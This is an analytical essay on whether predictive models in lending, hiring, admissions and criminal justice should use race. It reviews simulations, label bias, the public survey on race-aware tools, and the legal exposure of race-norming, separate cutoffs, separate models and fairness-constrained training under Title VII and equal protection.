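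Recovering race matters to a prediction only if race carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack. Gillis and Spiess's mortgage simulation shows this, though they draw a somewhat different lesson from it. They started from 1990 mortgage applications in the Boston area, which had about fifty variables for each applicant. The records show who got a loan but not who defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults, matching the overall rate to published figures. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 2,000 simulated borrowers and used it to predict default for 2,000 others.

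The predicted risks of white, Black and Hispanic borrowers differed when race was an input. The differences hardly changed when the researchers removed race, and they shrank but did not disappear when the researchers also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The conclusion that deleting inputs does little to close a gap is sound, but the simulation does not show how far the model inferred race from the other variables. The simulated borrowers' defaults did not depend on race once the other variables were known, so by the averaging identity, including race could hardly have changed the predictions. The gap that remained after race was removed therefore mainly reflects differences in variables such as income and debt. The run without the ten variables is more informative, because it shows how much of the gap remained with the other forty or so.

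Gillis and Spiess also explain how removing race as an input could widen a gap. Credit scores may count loans from finance companies less favorably than loans from banks, and minority borrowers may rely more on finance companies. If so, the score predicts their creditworthiness less accurately. A model can give the score less weight for those borrowers only if it can identify them.

### An admissions simulation with three algorithms

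*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example about sales staff. Managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. A model without sex as an input has to weight the ratings the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women's future sales. If sex is added as an input, the model can use the ratings for men and ignore them for women.

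They then tested the idea on data from a federal survey that followed a national sample of people who were in eighth grade in 1988. They kept those who had attended a four-year college and had answered the survey in 2000, which left 4,274 white and 469 Black students. Each algorithm used high school grades, test scores and similar records to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, roughly a B minus. About 18 percent of the white students and 30 percent of the Black students had averages that low. The simulated college admitted the half of the students with the lowest predicted chance of falling below 2.75.

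The researchers compared three algorithms. The first was race-blind. The second used race to adjust high school records so that their averages were equal for Black and white students, then made its predictions from the adjusted records. The third received race as an input. With low-grade students held at 14 percent of the admitted class, Black students made up 7 percent of the class under the race-blind algorithm, 11 percent under the one with adjusted records, and 19 percent under the one that received race.

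The race-aware algorithm did better because the link between high school records and college grades differed by race. The race-blind algorithm put some Black students in the riskiest fifth whom the race-aware one put in the safest tenth. A single weight on race raises or lowers every Black student's score together, so it does little to reorder them. Reordering them this much requires the other inputs, such as test scores, to count differently depending on race.

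Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues first reported the simulation in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), where they concluded that a preference for fairness should not change how anyone makes the prediction. They argued that a college that wants a more diverse class should use the most accurate prediction it can get, with race as an input, and then act on its preference when choosing whom to admit.

The 19 percent figure involves race at that later step too. To find what each algorithm made possible, the researchers ranked Black and white students separately and took as many from each list as a chosen target required, which amounts to separate cutoffs. Black students were about 10 percent of the sample. If the simulation counted every student equally, 19 percent of the admitted half would be about 450 people, or nearly all of the 469 Black students. The result shows that a college could admit many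 more Black students at the same level of grades, but it does not show that adding a race column alone would have this effect.

### How much accuracy race adds

Adding race to a model can change many decisions while barely affecting its overall accuracy. In the training program where 80 percent of group B and 65 percent of group A succeed, adding race lowers the average squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes, from 0.2176 to 0.2140. The error falls by less than 2 percent, but the decision changes for all 200 members of group B.

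A model that performs well overall can also misjudge one group. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict which patients would leave outpatient treatment for opioid addiction early and which would stay beyond 180 days, using records of patients discharged from American programs between 2015 and 2019. Race was among the influential inputs. The models' overall performance appeared acceptable, but they overestimated the chance that Black patients would leave early. The race input need not be the cause, since a race-blind model can also misjudge a group. The researchers' corrections narrowed particular gaps but often raised the error rate for another group or lowered overall accuracy.

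Two studies suggest that adding race to a model improves its predictions slightly overall and more for a minority. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared six types of model, the best of which was right a little over 67 percent of the time, and found that adding race made little or no difference for three of them. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) studied lung-function equations. Adding race to a British model that already used height cut the error by 47 percent for Black people and by at most 3 percent for white people. The benefit for Black people fell to 25 percent when the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status. A race-blind model fitted mostly to white people is already nearly right for them, so adding race helps them little. Race also adds less for everyone as the model includes more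 of the facts that race was standing in for.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

The calculations so far assume that the data record the outcome we want to predict, but often they record a substitute. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only whether police arrested the person again. Researchers call the resulting error label bias. It can make adding race as an input harmful even when doing so improves every accuracy figure the builder can see.

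Suppose police arrest members of group B after 70 percent of their offenses and members of group A after only 40 percent. If two people, one from each group, have the same number of past arrests, the person from group A probably committed more offenses and so is more likely to offend again. Say the chance of a new offense is 50 percent for the person from group A and 40 percent for the person from group B. The chance of a new arrest is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent for the person from group A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent for the person from group B.

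A model that predicts arrests and uses race as an input will rank group B as riskier, when group A is actually the riskier group. If group A again makes up four fifths of the people with that record, a race-blind model predicts 21.6 percent for everyone with it. That greatly underestimates crime in both groups, but it does not rank them in the wrong order.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general result about cases like this. If, among people alike in every other input, an input goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse, then a model that enters it linearly will usually predict the true outcome better without it. Their example is neighborhood, but the same would be true of race wherever police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. They also prove that extra inputs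 still help if the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any input.

Nobody can check the condition from the data alone, because it depends on an outcome that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests in one large county and of later rearrests, but had to simulate later crimes. Leaving out neighborhood gave better predictions if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, but including it was better if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

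Whether a model should use race therefore depends on whether the bias is in an input or in the outcome being predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A model uses past arrests to predict who will miss a court date, and the court records missed dates accurately. If race is an input, the model will give less weight to Black defendants' arrests, which lowers their scores. If the model instead predicts new arrests, and the false arrests continue, including race can raise Black defendants' scores.

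In one health care case, researchers had both the recorded and the true outcome. Hospitals picked patients for extra care using a commercial tool that predicted medical costs as a substitute for medical need. Black patients tend to get less care than equally sick white patients, and so cost less. The tool predicted costs equally well for both races, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so a check of its accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, replacing cost with a better measure would have raised the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

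Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a privacy-protecting copy of the same hospital data to compare two models that both predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it enrolled more Black patients at every program size. The researchers dropped race together with age, sex and past spending, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race. But it shows that a builder who cannot replace a bad outcome measure may do better with fewer inputs.

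Label bias also affects estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, studied data on COMPAS, the sentencing tool in the Loomis case. They argue that critics exaggerate this loss by measuring errors against rearrests, which are racially skewed. If the skew is real, a model that predicts rearrests less accurately may well predict crime more accurately. The size of that gain is as hard to establish as the original loss, because the same data are missing.

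A related problem is that data often show outcomes only for people who were accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by talented women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. A model trained on the firm's employees will then underrate female applicants. Their admissions simulation has a similar limitation. Every student in it had attended a four-year college, so it cannot show how students whom no college admitted would have done. College grades may also be biased, as they recognize with the hypothetical example of a campus so hostile to women that it lowers their grades.

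Including race as an input can even reverse the direction in which bias in past decisions pushes a model's predictions. In the analysis of police searches in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), greater bias among officers can move the racial gap in predictions in opposite directions depending on whether the model includes race, unless the other inputs are enough to identify race. A simulation that assumes unbiased searches, hiring or grading will miss these effects.

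### Whether the public would accept race as an input

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021), Nyarko, Goel and Sommers tested whether people object to race in a model on principle or because of what they expect it to do. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 American adults, chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity, about tools that estimate whether a defendant is dangerous to release before trial. Half the respondents chose between a tool that used race and one that did not, and the other half made the same choice for gender.

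Among respondents given no further information, 90 percent preferred the race-blind tool, and 76 percent preferred it strongly. Fewer, 65 percent, preferred a gender-blind tool. Other respondents first read a passage in which experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations while letting white men go, so that three past arrests mean less for a Black defendant, and that a race-blind tool therefore overstates his risk. These respondents averaged close to 0 on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer race-specific). The researchers repeated the test with 209 computer scientists and 249 practicing lawyers and found shifts of similar size.

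Another 613 people saw release rates instead of an argument. The blind tool always released half of the Black and half of the white defendants, while the tool that used race (or gender) released anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of the Black (or female) defendants. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released, but never as high as it did among people who read the argument. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool, people responded almost the same way as those given no information. The researchers infer that most people start out assuming that a race input will hurt Black defendants.

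That is persuasive evidence that many people judge a race input by its effects. The evidence about their initial views is thinner, since only 126 people received no information, and about half of those answered about race. Respondents also learned nothing about public safety, which the researchers omitted to keep the survey simple, and the passage they read gave only one side. It treats arrests as a biased input, but a real tool of this kind would probably also have been trained to predict new arrests, and then including race might raise Black defendants' scores. Respondents who came to favor the race-specific tool were relying on an effect that such a tool might not have.

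Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers build one model with race and one without it, and adopt the one with race only if it benefits the disadvantaged group. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the program would include race when group B does better than its scores predict and leave it out when group B does worse, even though including race gains the program 200 in both cases. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether choosing a model on that basis is legal.

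## Using race when a person is scored

A builder can use race in four ways when a model scores a new person. Race can be an input, each racial group can have its own model, each group can have its own cutoff, or the scores can be converted to ranks among people of the same race. All four require every new applicant's race, so the builder must also decide how to handle people who decline to give it or who belong to two groups. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim treats some uses of race at this stage as legally uncertain rather than forbidden, and the degree of uncertainty depends heavily on the technique.

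### Race as an ordinary input

In the earlier bank example, the model has a race column with a weight of −0.41, and the bank applies one cutoff to everyone. The weight lowers all Black applicants' scores without changing their order relative to one another. The bank could therefore make exactly the same decisions by dropping the race term after fitting, keeping the other weights, and refusing white applicants above 0.10 and Black applicants above about 0.143. A single race weight with one cutoff is equivalent to a separate cutoff for each race.

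A single weight for race can also be far too crude. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which one measurement perfectly predicts success within each group. Everyone above zero succeeds in the majority group, while everyone below zero succeeds in the minority group. No linear formula with one weight for the measurement and one for the group can be right more than half the time in both groups, because the measurement has to count in the same direction for everyone. Decision trees can branch on race, but trees of limited size have a similar problem. For some data, the best single tree gets at least a quarter of the cases wrong, while using a separate tree for each group gets none wrong.

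### A separate model for each group

Here the builder fits a separate model to each race's past cases and scores each new applicant with the model for that applicant's race. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent 2020) quotes an illustration of Dwork's in which the able students of a majority group go into finance and those of a minority group go into math. A single model built to find able students will give most weight to finance, because most of the data comes from the majority. With separate models, math can count in favor of minority students and finance in favor of majority students.

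One formula can hold both of the bank's models:

w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + a × (v₀ + v₁ × income + v₂ × debts)

Here a is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. An ordinary race input adds only v₀. Separate models also add v₁ and v₂, so debts can count much more heavily against white applicants than against Black applicants. As a result, two Black applicants can change places in the ranking.

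Dwork and colleagues fit several models for each group, each approving a different number of people, and then pick the combination with the lowest total cost. The builder defines that cost, which can count errors alone or add a penalty for any gap between the groups' approvals. The choice matters legally because a builder who counts only errors can claim to be pursuing accuracy, while a heavy penalty on the gap comes close to a quota.

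The practical difficulty with separate models is that a small group has few records to train on. The researchers address this by also training each group's model on other groups' records, at a reduced weight. They tested this on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no column in place of race, and it improved predictions much more often than it worsened them. When separate models were trained without other groups' records, a single model that included the group column did significantly better on a number of the datasets.

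They also trained classifiers to find photographs of people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women. The single classifier's top ten women included one in a tuxedo, which is more typical of men, and adding gender as an input left that top ten unchanged. Separate classifiers for men and women replaced two of the ten. Both approaches were 94.5 percent accurate, and the researchers offer the result only as an anecdote. They warn that using separate models, or even separate weights, is illegal in some jurisdictions for tasks such as hiring.

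### A separate cutoff for each group

A decision-maker can also leave the model alone and vary the cutoff by race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to choose the cutoffs so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. They call this condition equal opportunity:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

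Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the loan, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay it, and A is the applicant's group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 white applicants, of whom 900 would repay, and 1,000 Black applicants, of whom 850 would. At a risk cutoff of 0.10, it approves 720 of the white applicants who would repay, or 80 percent, and 612 of the Black applicants who would repay, or 72 percent. If raising the cutoff for Black applicants to 0.12 increases the 612 to 680, both rates are 80 percent and the condition holds. The condition does not limit loans to people who will default, so the higher cutoff may also lead the lender to approve more Black applicants who will default.

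To find the cutoffs, the bank needs scores, races and outcomes for past applicants, including some it would once have refused. After that it needs only each applicant's score and race. The bank could therefore apply the method to a score bought from a vendor without seeing the formula behind it.

Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender would profit from people with less than an 18 percent chance of defaulting on at least one account, and compared the lender's profit under each rule.

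| Rule | How the lender sets the cutoffs | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, at the score where 82 percent do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff, where 82 percent of everyone does not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approve the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
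| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Separate cutoffs chosen purely for profit earned this lender barely more than a single cutoff, so it had little accuracy-based justification for using them. Equal opportunity costs the lender about 7 percent of its profit. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear that cost because it can invest in better predictions, while creditworthy people in a group that the score predicts badly can do nothing to improve those predictions.

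They also prove that statistics of this kind cannot show why a gap exists. In one imagined case, the best score relies on race or on a stand-in for it, such as a great-great-grandfather's occupation. In another, it relies only on wealth, which directly affects repayment. The figures for score, race and repayment can be identical in both cases, though a court would see a large difference between them.

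### Scores adjusted within each group: the aptitude test and the 1991 ban

Adjusting scores within each group means replacing a person's raw score with their rank among people of the same race. The US government did this on a large scale with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests of mental and manual skills that was the country's most widely used employment test by the late 1980s. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, used the scores to refer job seekers to employers. It had a statistical analysis suggesting that the test could help select workers for all 12,000 jobs in the economy.

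Ranking people by raw score would have produced large racial gaps, and probably a disparate-impact problem under Griggs. The department therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group, a practice known as race-norming. Bent repeats a published example in which a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. An office that referred everyone above the 80th percentile would then refer only the Black candidate. Race-norming produces demographic parity because the same share of each group scores above any given percentile.

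Race-norming became one of the most divisive issues in the debate over civil rights reform. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a 1990 bill because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota, and some people believed it would have required race-norming. In 1991 Senator Alan Simpson proposed banning discriminatory adjustments to the results of "ability tests." His bill stalled, but a bipartisan compromise that September included similar language, which became section 703(l) of Title VII.

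Section 703(l) covers employers that are choosing or referring candidates for jobs or promotions. Because of a candidate's race, color, religion, sex or national origin, they may not adjust a score on an employment related test, apply a different cutoff, or change the result in any other way. The first two prohibitions describe within-group scores and separate cutoffs almost exactly. The section has no exception for good motives or for accuracy.

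Courts have applied section 703(l) to programs meant to help minorities. In Dean v. City of Shreveport (2006), a federal appeals court held that a city had used different cutoffs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex, and that even an otherwise valid affirmative action plan must obey the section. Another appeals court reasoned in 2001 that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would be race-norming. On physical tests, however, courts have let employers require thirty push-ups from men and fourteen from women, on the ground that men's and women's bodies differ and the two cutoffs are equally demanding.

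Bent's example shows that the ban can also cover separate models. A city promotes firefighters on a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the reverse. The city therefore gives the written exam 75 percent of the weight for white candidates and 25 percent for everyone else. Bent concludes that this violates Title VII even though the city's reasons are legitimate.

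### Whether a hiring model is an "employment related test"

Bent thinks section 703(l) would not apply if the city replaced its exams with a machine-learning model that predicted success from candidates' records. Congress never defined "employment related tests," but in the same 1991 Act it used the broader phrase "employment practice" for disparate impact. The federal disability statute lists employment tests alongside "other selection criteria," and federal guidelines from 1978 cover "tests and other selection procedures." If "test" meant any method of selection, the extra words in the disability statute and the guidelines would be unnecessary.

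Bent adds that participants in the 1991 debates discussed only aptitude tests and similar exams, not other ways of choosing staff. He imagines an employer with a valid affirmative action plan that interviews white applicants with a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. He argues that nothing in the text or history of section 703(l) suggests that it forbids this, since a grade average predicts success without being an employment test. He would treat a model that draws on such facts the same way.

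The textual argument is good, but it is most persuasive for models that use résumés and work histories. Many hiring tools instead score an applicant's answers to questions or performance in a game, and these are tests in any ordinary sense. A model that takes an exam result as one input and weights it differently by race arguably alters that result. The aptitude battery was also a statistical tool for predicting job performance from many measurements, so a court might see little difference in purpose between it and a predictive model.

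The argument from history has also weakened since Bostock (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII's words can reach situations its drafters never imagined. Even if Bent's reading is correct, it only removes the obstacle of section 703(l). The employer would still face the general ban on disparate treatment, which Bent answers with a separate defense based on affirmative action.

### Hellman's argument for separate models

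In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that using separate models for different races is not always disparate treatment. She writes about constitutional law, and her example is a state that predicts which defendants will commit new crimes. She concedes that separate cutoffs are unlikely to survive in court. If a white defendant counts as high risk at a score of six but a Black defendant only at eight, the state has classified people by race and treated them differently as a result.

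She proposes using race only to decide which other facts are informative. If unstable housing predicts new crimes for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the model would count housing only for white defendants. This treats the groups differently in that the state looks at different facts for each, but alike in that it judges each person only on facts that are relevant for that person.

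To choose between these two descriptions, Hellman looks for racial classifications that courts have allowed without strict scrutiny. One is the census question about race, which people must answer or risk a fine. A federal trial court upheld it in Morales v. Daley (2000), reasoning that collecting information is not the same as using it to treat people differently. Hellman infers that a classification must affect people fairly directly to count as disparate treatment.

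Her other example is the suspect description. After a victim in Oneonta, New York, said that her attacker was Black, the police sought out the town's Black residents, and a federal appeals court found no equal protection violation. Hellman's explanation is that the police relied on a generalization about witnesses (that their descriptions are usually worth following), not one about Black people. She concludes that a generalization raises the constitutional problem only when it is about a racial group.

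She then applies both principles to the housing example. Race affects the defendant only indirectly, by determining whether housing counts. The generalization is about housing and crime among people of a given race, not about one race being more dangerous. Hellman also objects to calling this affirmative action, because the aim is to make each group's predictions as accurate as possible. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about European law.

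The Supreme Court has not ruled on either of Hellman's examples, and she acknowledges that the case law may have no consistent logic. She claims only that the legality of such models is an open question.

### The objection that race still changes the outcome

The best objection to Hellman's argument is that the defendant's race can still determine the result. Suppose there are equal numbers of white and Black defendants, half of each group has unstable housing, and the defendants are otherwise alike.

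| Share who commit a new crime | White defendants | Black defendants | Race-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Unstable housing | 40% | 30% | 35% |

These numbers are favorable to Hellman, since both groups reoffend at 30 percent overall and the model rates neither as more dangerous. But if a judge detains everyone above 33 percent, a white defendant with unstable housing goes to jail and a Black defendant with the same record goes home. If the judge detains everyone above 27 percent, a Black defendant with stable housing goes to jail and a white one goes home. In both cases, changing a defendant's race entry and rerunning the model would reverse the decision.

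Hellman can reply that the same is true of suspect descriptions. A white resident of Oneonta would not have been a suspect, and the court still found no violation. If every outcome that depends on race were disparate treatment, the police could not use race in a description at all, a position that some scholars defend. So the dispute depends on whether the model resembles the witness. The witness had encountered the attacker, whereas the model's rule about housing comes from other people's records. In Manhart, a pension case, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of inference from a group to one of its members.

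The annuities in Norris are an even closer comparison, because separate mortality tables for men and women are in effect separate models for each sex. Arizona lost, although it could have argued that the tables generalized about age and death, given a person's sex, and used only the facts relevant to each sex. Norris was a Title VII case and Hellman limits her argument to the Constitution, but an employer could hardly rely on that argument while Norris stands.

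The principle that the effect must be direct is also hard to apply here. Census answers affect people much later, through many other decisions, while the model uses race and produces the score in the same calculation. A full separate model also reflects both the meaning of particular facts and the group's overall rate of new crimes. If that rate is higher for Black defendants, their scores will include a generalization about a racial group, which Hellman says triggers strict scrutiny. Her argument therefore supports a narrower design than Dwork's.

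The Harvard admissions decision has since made the argument harder to win. Hellman, in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024), describes equal protection as two distinct prohibitions, one on treating people differently by race and one on intending to harm a group. On that account, a good purpose can save a policy only if the policy does not treat people differently by race. In an essay on legacy preferences, Hellman also observes that Chief Justice Roberts looked at effects when he reasoned that a benefit for some applicants is a burden on the rest. That reasoning could extend to a model that uses race indirectly, at least where applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

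### The four techniques in order of legal exposure

From most to least exposed, the techniques rank as follows.

1. **Scores adjusted within each group.** Congress passed section 703(l) to end this practice. It also equalizes the groups' ranks without regard to how anyone later performs, so an employer cannot even plead accuracy.
2. **A separate cutoff for each group.** Section 703(l) names this too, and Hellman, who defends other uses of race, concedes the constitutional point. It ranks slightly lower because a separate cutoff can sometimes correct a score that overstates one group's risk.
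3. **Race as an ordinary input.** Section 703(l) does not name it, and Bent's reading might exempt many models altogether. But Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, conclude that the constitutional cases bar formal numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. Hellman's argument does not help, because a single race weight does not change how any other fact counts. A court that noticed the equivalence with two cutoffs would have little reason to rank this technique below them.
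4. **A separate model for each group.** This is the only one of the four with a developed argument that it is not disparate treatment. No court has accepted that argument, and it gives no protection to an employer that weights a real exam differently by race.

The order matters most to a government agency, which must comply with the Constitution and may not be making hiring decisions. It makes no difference to the bank's lending, because Regulation B prohibits all four techniques.

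## Using race to train or choose a model that never receives it

The bank can also use its race column earlier, while it fits the formula or when it chooses among finished formulas. In both cases, the formula never receives a new applicant's race, so changing the race on an application cannot change the score. Many lawyers and engineers see this as a safe compromise, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that a number of companies selling applicant-screening tools advertise it. Its safety depends on how the builder uses race during training. Some methods use race to remove racial information from the other inputs, while others use it to close a gap in outcomes.

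### Fitting with race, then giving everyone the same race

In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed fitting a model with race as an input, then scoring every new person with the same value in the race column, usually the column's average.

Suppose a company predicts trainees' scores on a final assessment from their years of experience. When the company includes race, each year adds 2 points and membership in group B subtracts 10. Each extra year also lowers the chance that a trainee belongs to group B by 5 percentage points. If the company leaves race out, the software gives experience a different weight:

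blind weight = b + g × d

Here b is the weight on experience when race is in the model, g is the weight on race, and d is the change in the probability of belonging to group B with each extra year of experience. The blind weight is 2 + (−10 × −0.05) = 2.5, and 0.5 of it comes from the correlation between experience and race. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The blind model scores a trainee with ten years of experience 15 points above one with four years, and the two-step procedure reduces the gap to 12. If group B makes up a fifth of trainees, the second step subtracts 2 points from everyone, which leaves the order unchanged.

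The procedure removes racial information whether that information hurts a minority or helps it. In the bank example, race lowered Black applicants' predicted risk. With the race column set to 0.25 for everyone, applicants of both races score about 0.12, and the bank refuses them all, as it did with the race-blind formula. If zip codes had been lowering some Black applicants' scores to reflect their lower risk, the procedure would undo that. A builder who hopes to help a minority this way should check the sign of g first.

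### Yang and Dobbie's test on New York defendants

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) apply the procedure to predicting the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. They also propose a second version that fits the model to white defendants only and applies it to everyone, to avoid learning from Black defendants' criminal records, which biased policing may have inflated.

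They illustrate both with 100 invented defendants, half Black and half white. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a criminal record, as do three in ten of the white defendants. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points. The effect of a record grows by 16.6 points because defendants with records are about 50 points more likely to be Black than those without, and half of 33.0 is roughly 16.6.

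| How the model treats race | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Receives it as an input | 20% | 80% |
| Never uses it | 32% | 67% |
| Fits with race, then gives everyone the same value | 37% | 64% |
| Fits to white defendants only | 20% | 53% |

The first row matches what the invented defendants actually did, so the two-step model overstates the risk for white defendants by 17 points and understates it for Black defendants by 16. Yang and Dobbie accept this because they want predictions free of race. They regard the remaining 27-point gap as legitimate because it comes from differences in records. Anyone who thinks the records themselves reflect biased policing will be less satisfied, and Yang and Dobbie concede that they know of no systematic way to correct for that bias.

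Their real data covered every arraignment in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, about 1.46 million cases. They kept 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, because a defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Sixteen percent of the Black defendants and 10 percent of the white defendants missed at least one court date. Every input they tested was correlated with race, including age, prior convictions and the current charge.

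Including race changed most of the weights only a little. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 percentage points in the model with race and 2.8 in the model without it. A drunk-driving charge lowered it by 6.4 points with race and 7.2 without. Being Black added 3.5 points in the model with race. Most of these differences made the blind model less favorable to Black defendants, because white defendants were older and more often faced drunk-driving charges. Fitting the model to white defendants alone changed the weights much more, and ten years of age then lowered the risk by only 1.2 points. Yang and Dobbie report that both procedures would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with the kind of algorithm courts commonly use. But even the model with race explained only 4.5 percent of the variation in missed court dates, so all these models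 predict individuals poorly.

They knew of no court system that used either procedure, though Pennsylvania came close. Its sentencing commission, while developing a risk scale, reported that race was a significant predictor of new crimes. The commission left race off the scale but controlled for it when setting the weights of the other factors.

### The legal case for partial blinding

In *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2019), Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach defend this approach under Title VII. A model that never uses race can still discriminate through proxies, and one that scores people by race exposes its user to a disparate-treatment claim, so they recommend using race in training but withholding it from the model in use. They compare training with race to the audits that employers and universities already conduct lawfully, and argue that no decision then rests on a racial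 classification.

Yang and Dobbie make a similar argument about the Constitution. They say their procedures satisfy the anticlassification principle because two people who differ only in race always get the same score. They rely partly on the census and suspect-description cases that Hellman uses, and partly on voting law. In Bush v. Vera (1996), the Supreme Court said that strict scrutiny does not apply merely because a legislature draws districts with race in mind. The plaintiff must show that the legislature subordinated other legitimate principles to race.

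Insurance law scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, by contrast, wrote that the procedure "explicitly discriminates" by group to prevent the effects of discrimination. The second version is more open to that charge than the first, since it discards all data on Black defendants because of their race. Its claim to neutrality is also weaker, because one could equally fit the model to Black defendants and apply it to white ones.

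### How fairness training can bring race back

Other training methods aim at equal outcomes. The builder tells the software to minimize a total such as

prediction errors + λ × (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

A larger λ penalizes the racial gap more heavily, so the software allows more errors in order to narrow it. The finished model does not receive race, but Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such methods, which they call disparate learning processes, can still treat people by race.

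Their argument begins with a model whose other inputs reveal race completely. If race can be calculated from the inputs x by some formula g(x), then any rule that uses both x and race can be rewritten as a rule that uses x alone:

f(x, race) = f(x, g(x))

Both rules make identical decisions about every applicant, so Lipton and colleagues think the second should be no less legally suspect. They acknowledge that inputs rarely predict race perfectly, but fairness training works only if they predict it to some extent. A builder also has an incentive to add inputs that predict only race, because they make the gap easier to close.

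They also prove that fairness training is never more accurate than separate cutoffs that approve the same share of each group. Suppose a lender must approve half of each group. The most accurate method is to approve the half of each group with the best odds of repaying, which requires a separate cutoff for each race. Any other rule that approves half of each group turns down someone with better odds in favor of someone in the same group with worse odds. The proof assumes that the builder knows the true odds, which may not hold if the records are biased.

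When the inputs only partly reveal group membership, fairness training favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whom an employer had judged only on experience. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women generally had longer hair. Fairness training nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women by giving weight to hair length. The model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would have ruled them out. Pope and Sydnor's procedure would have given hair a weight of about zero, because hair did not predict hiring among people with the same experience.

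The hair example is artificial, so the researchers turned to about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science, submitted over 11 years. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other inputs, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The resulting model admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. Fairness training could raise that to 77.6 percent at most. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and almost 100 percent with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. Of the 43 applicants who lost a place because of the fairness training, 5 were women.

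A later paper by Fazelpour and Lipton, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), explains the pattern. The training favored applicants to fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated fields such as machine learning. Women applying to male-dominated fields would therefore do worse, which could amplify the injustice the training was meant to correct.

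Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means equal rates.

| Dataset and protected attribute | No adjustment | Fairness training | Separate cutoffs, same accuracy as fairness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Marketing (marital status) | 82 | 102 | 100 |
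| Credit default (sex) | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employees who quit (marital status) | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customers who leave (marital status) | 49 | 84 | 100 |

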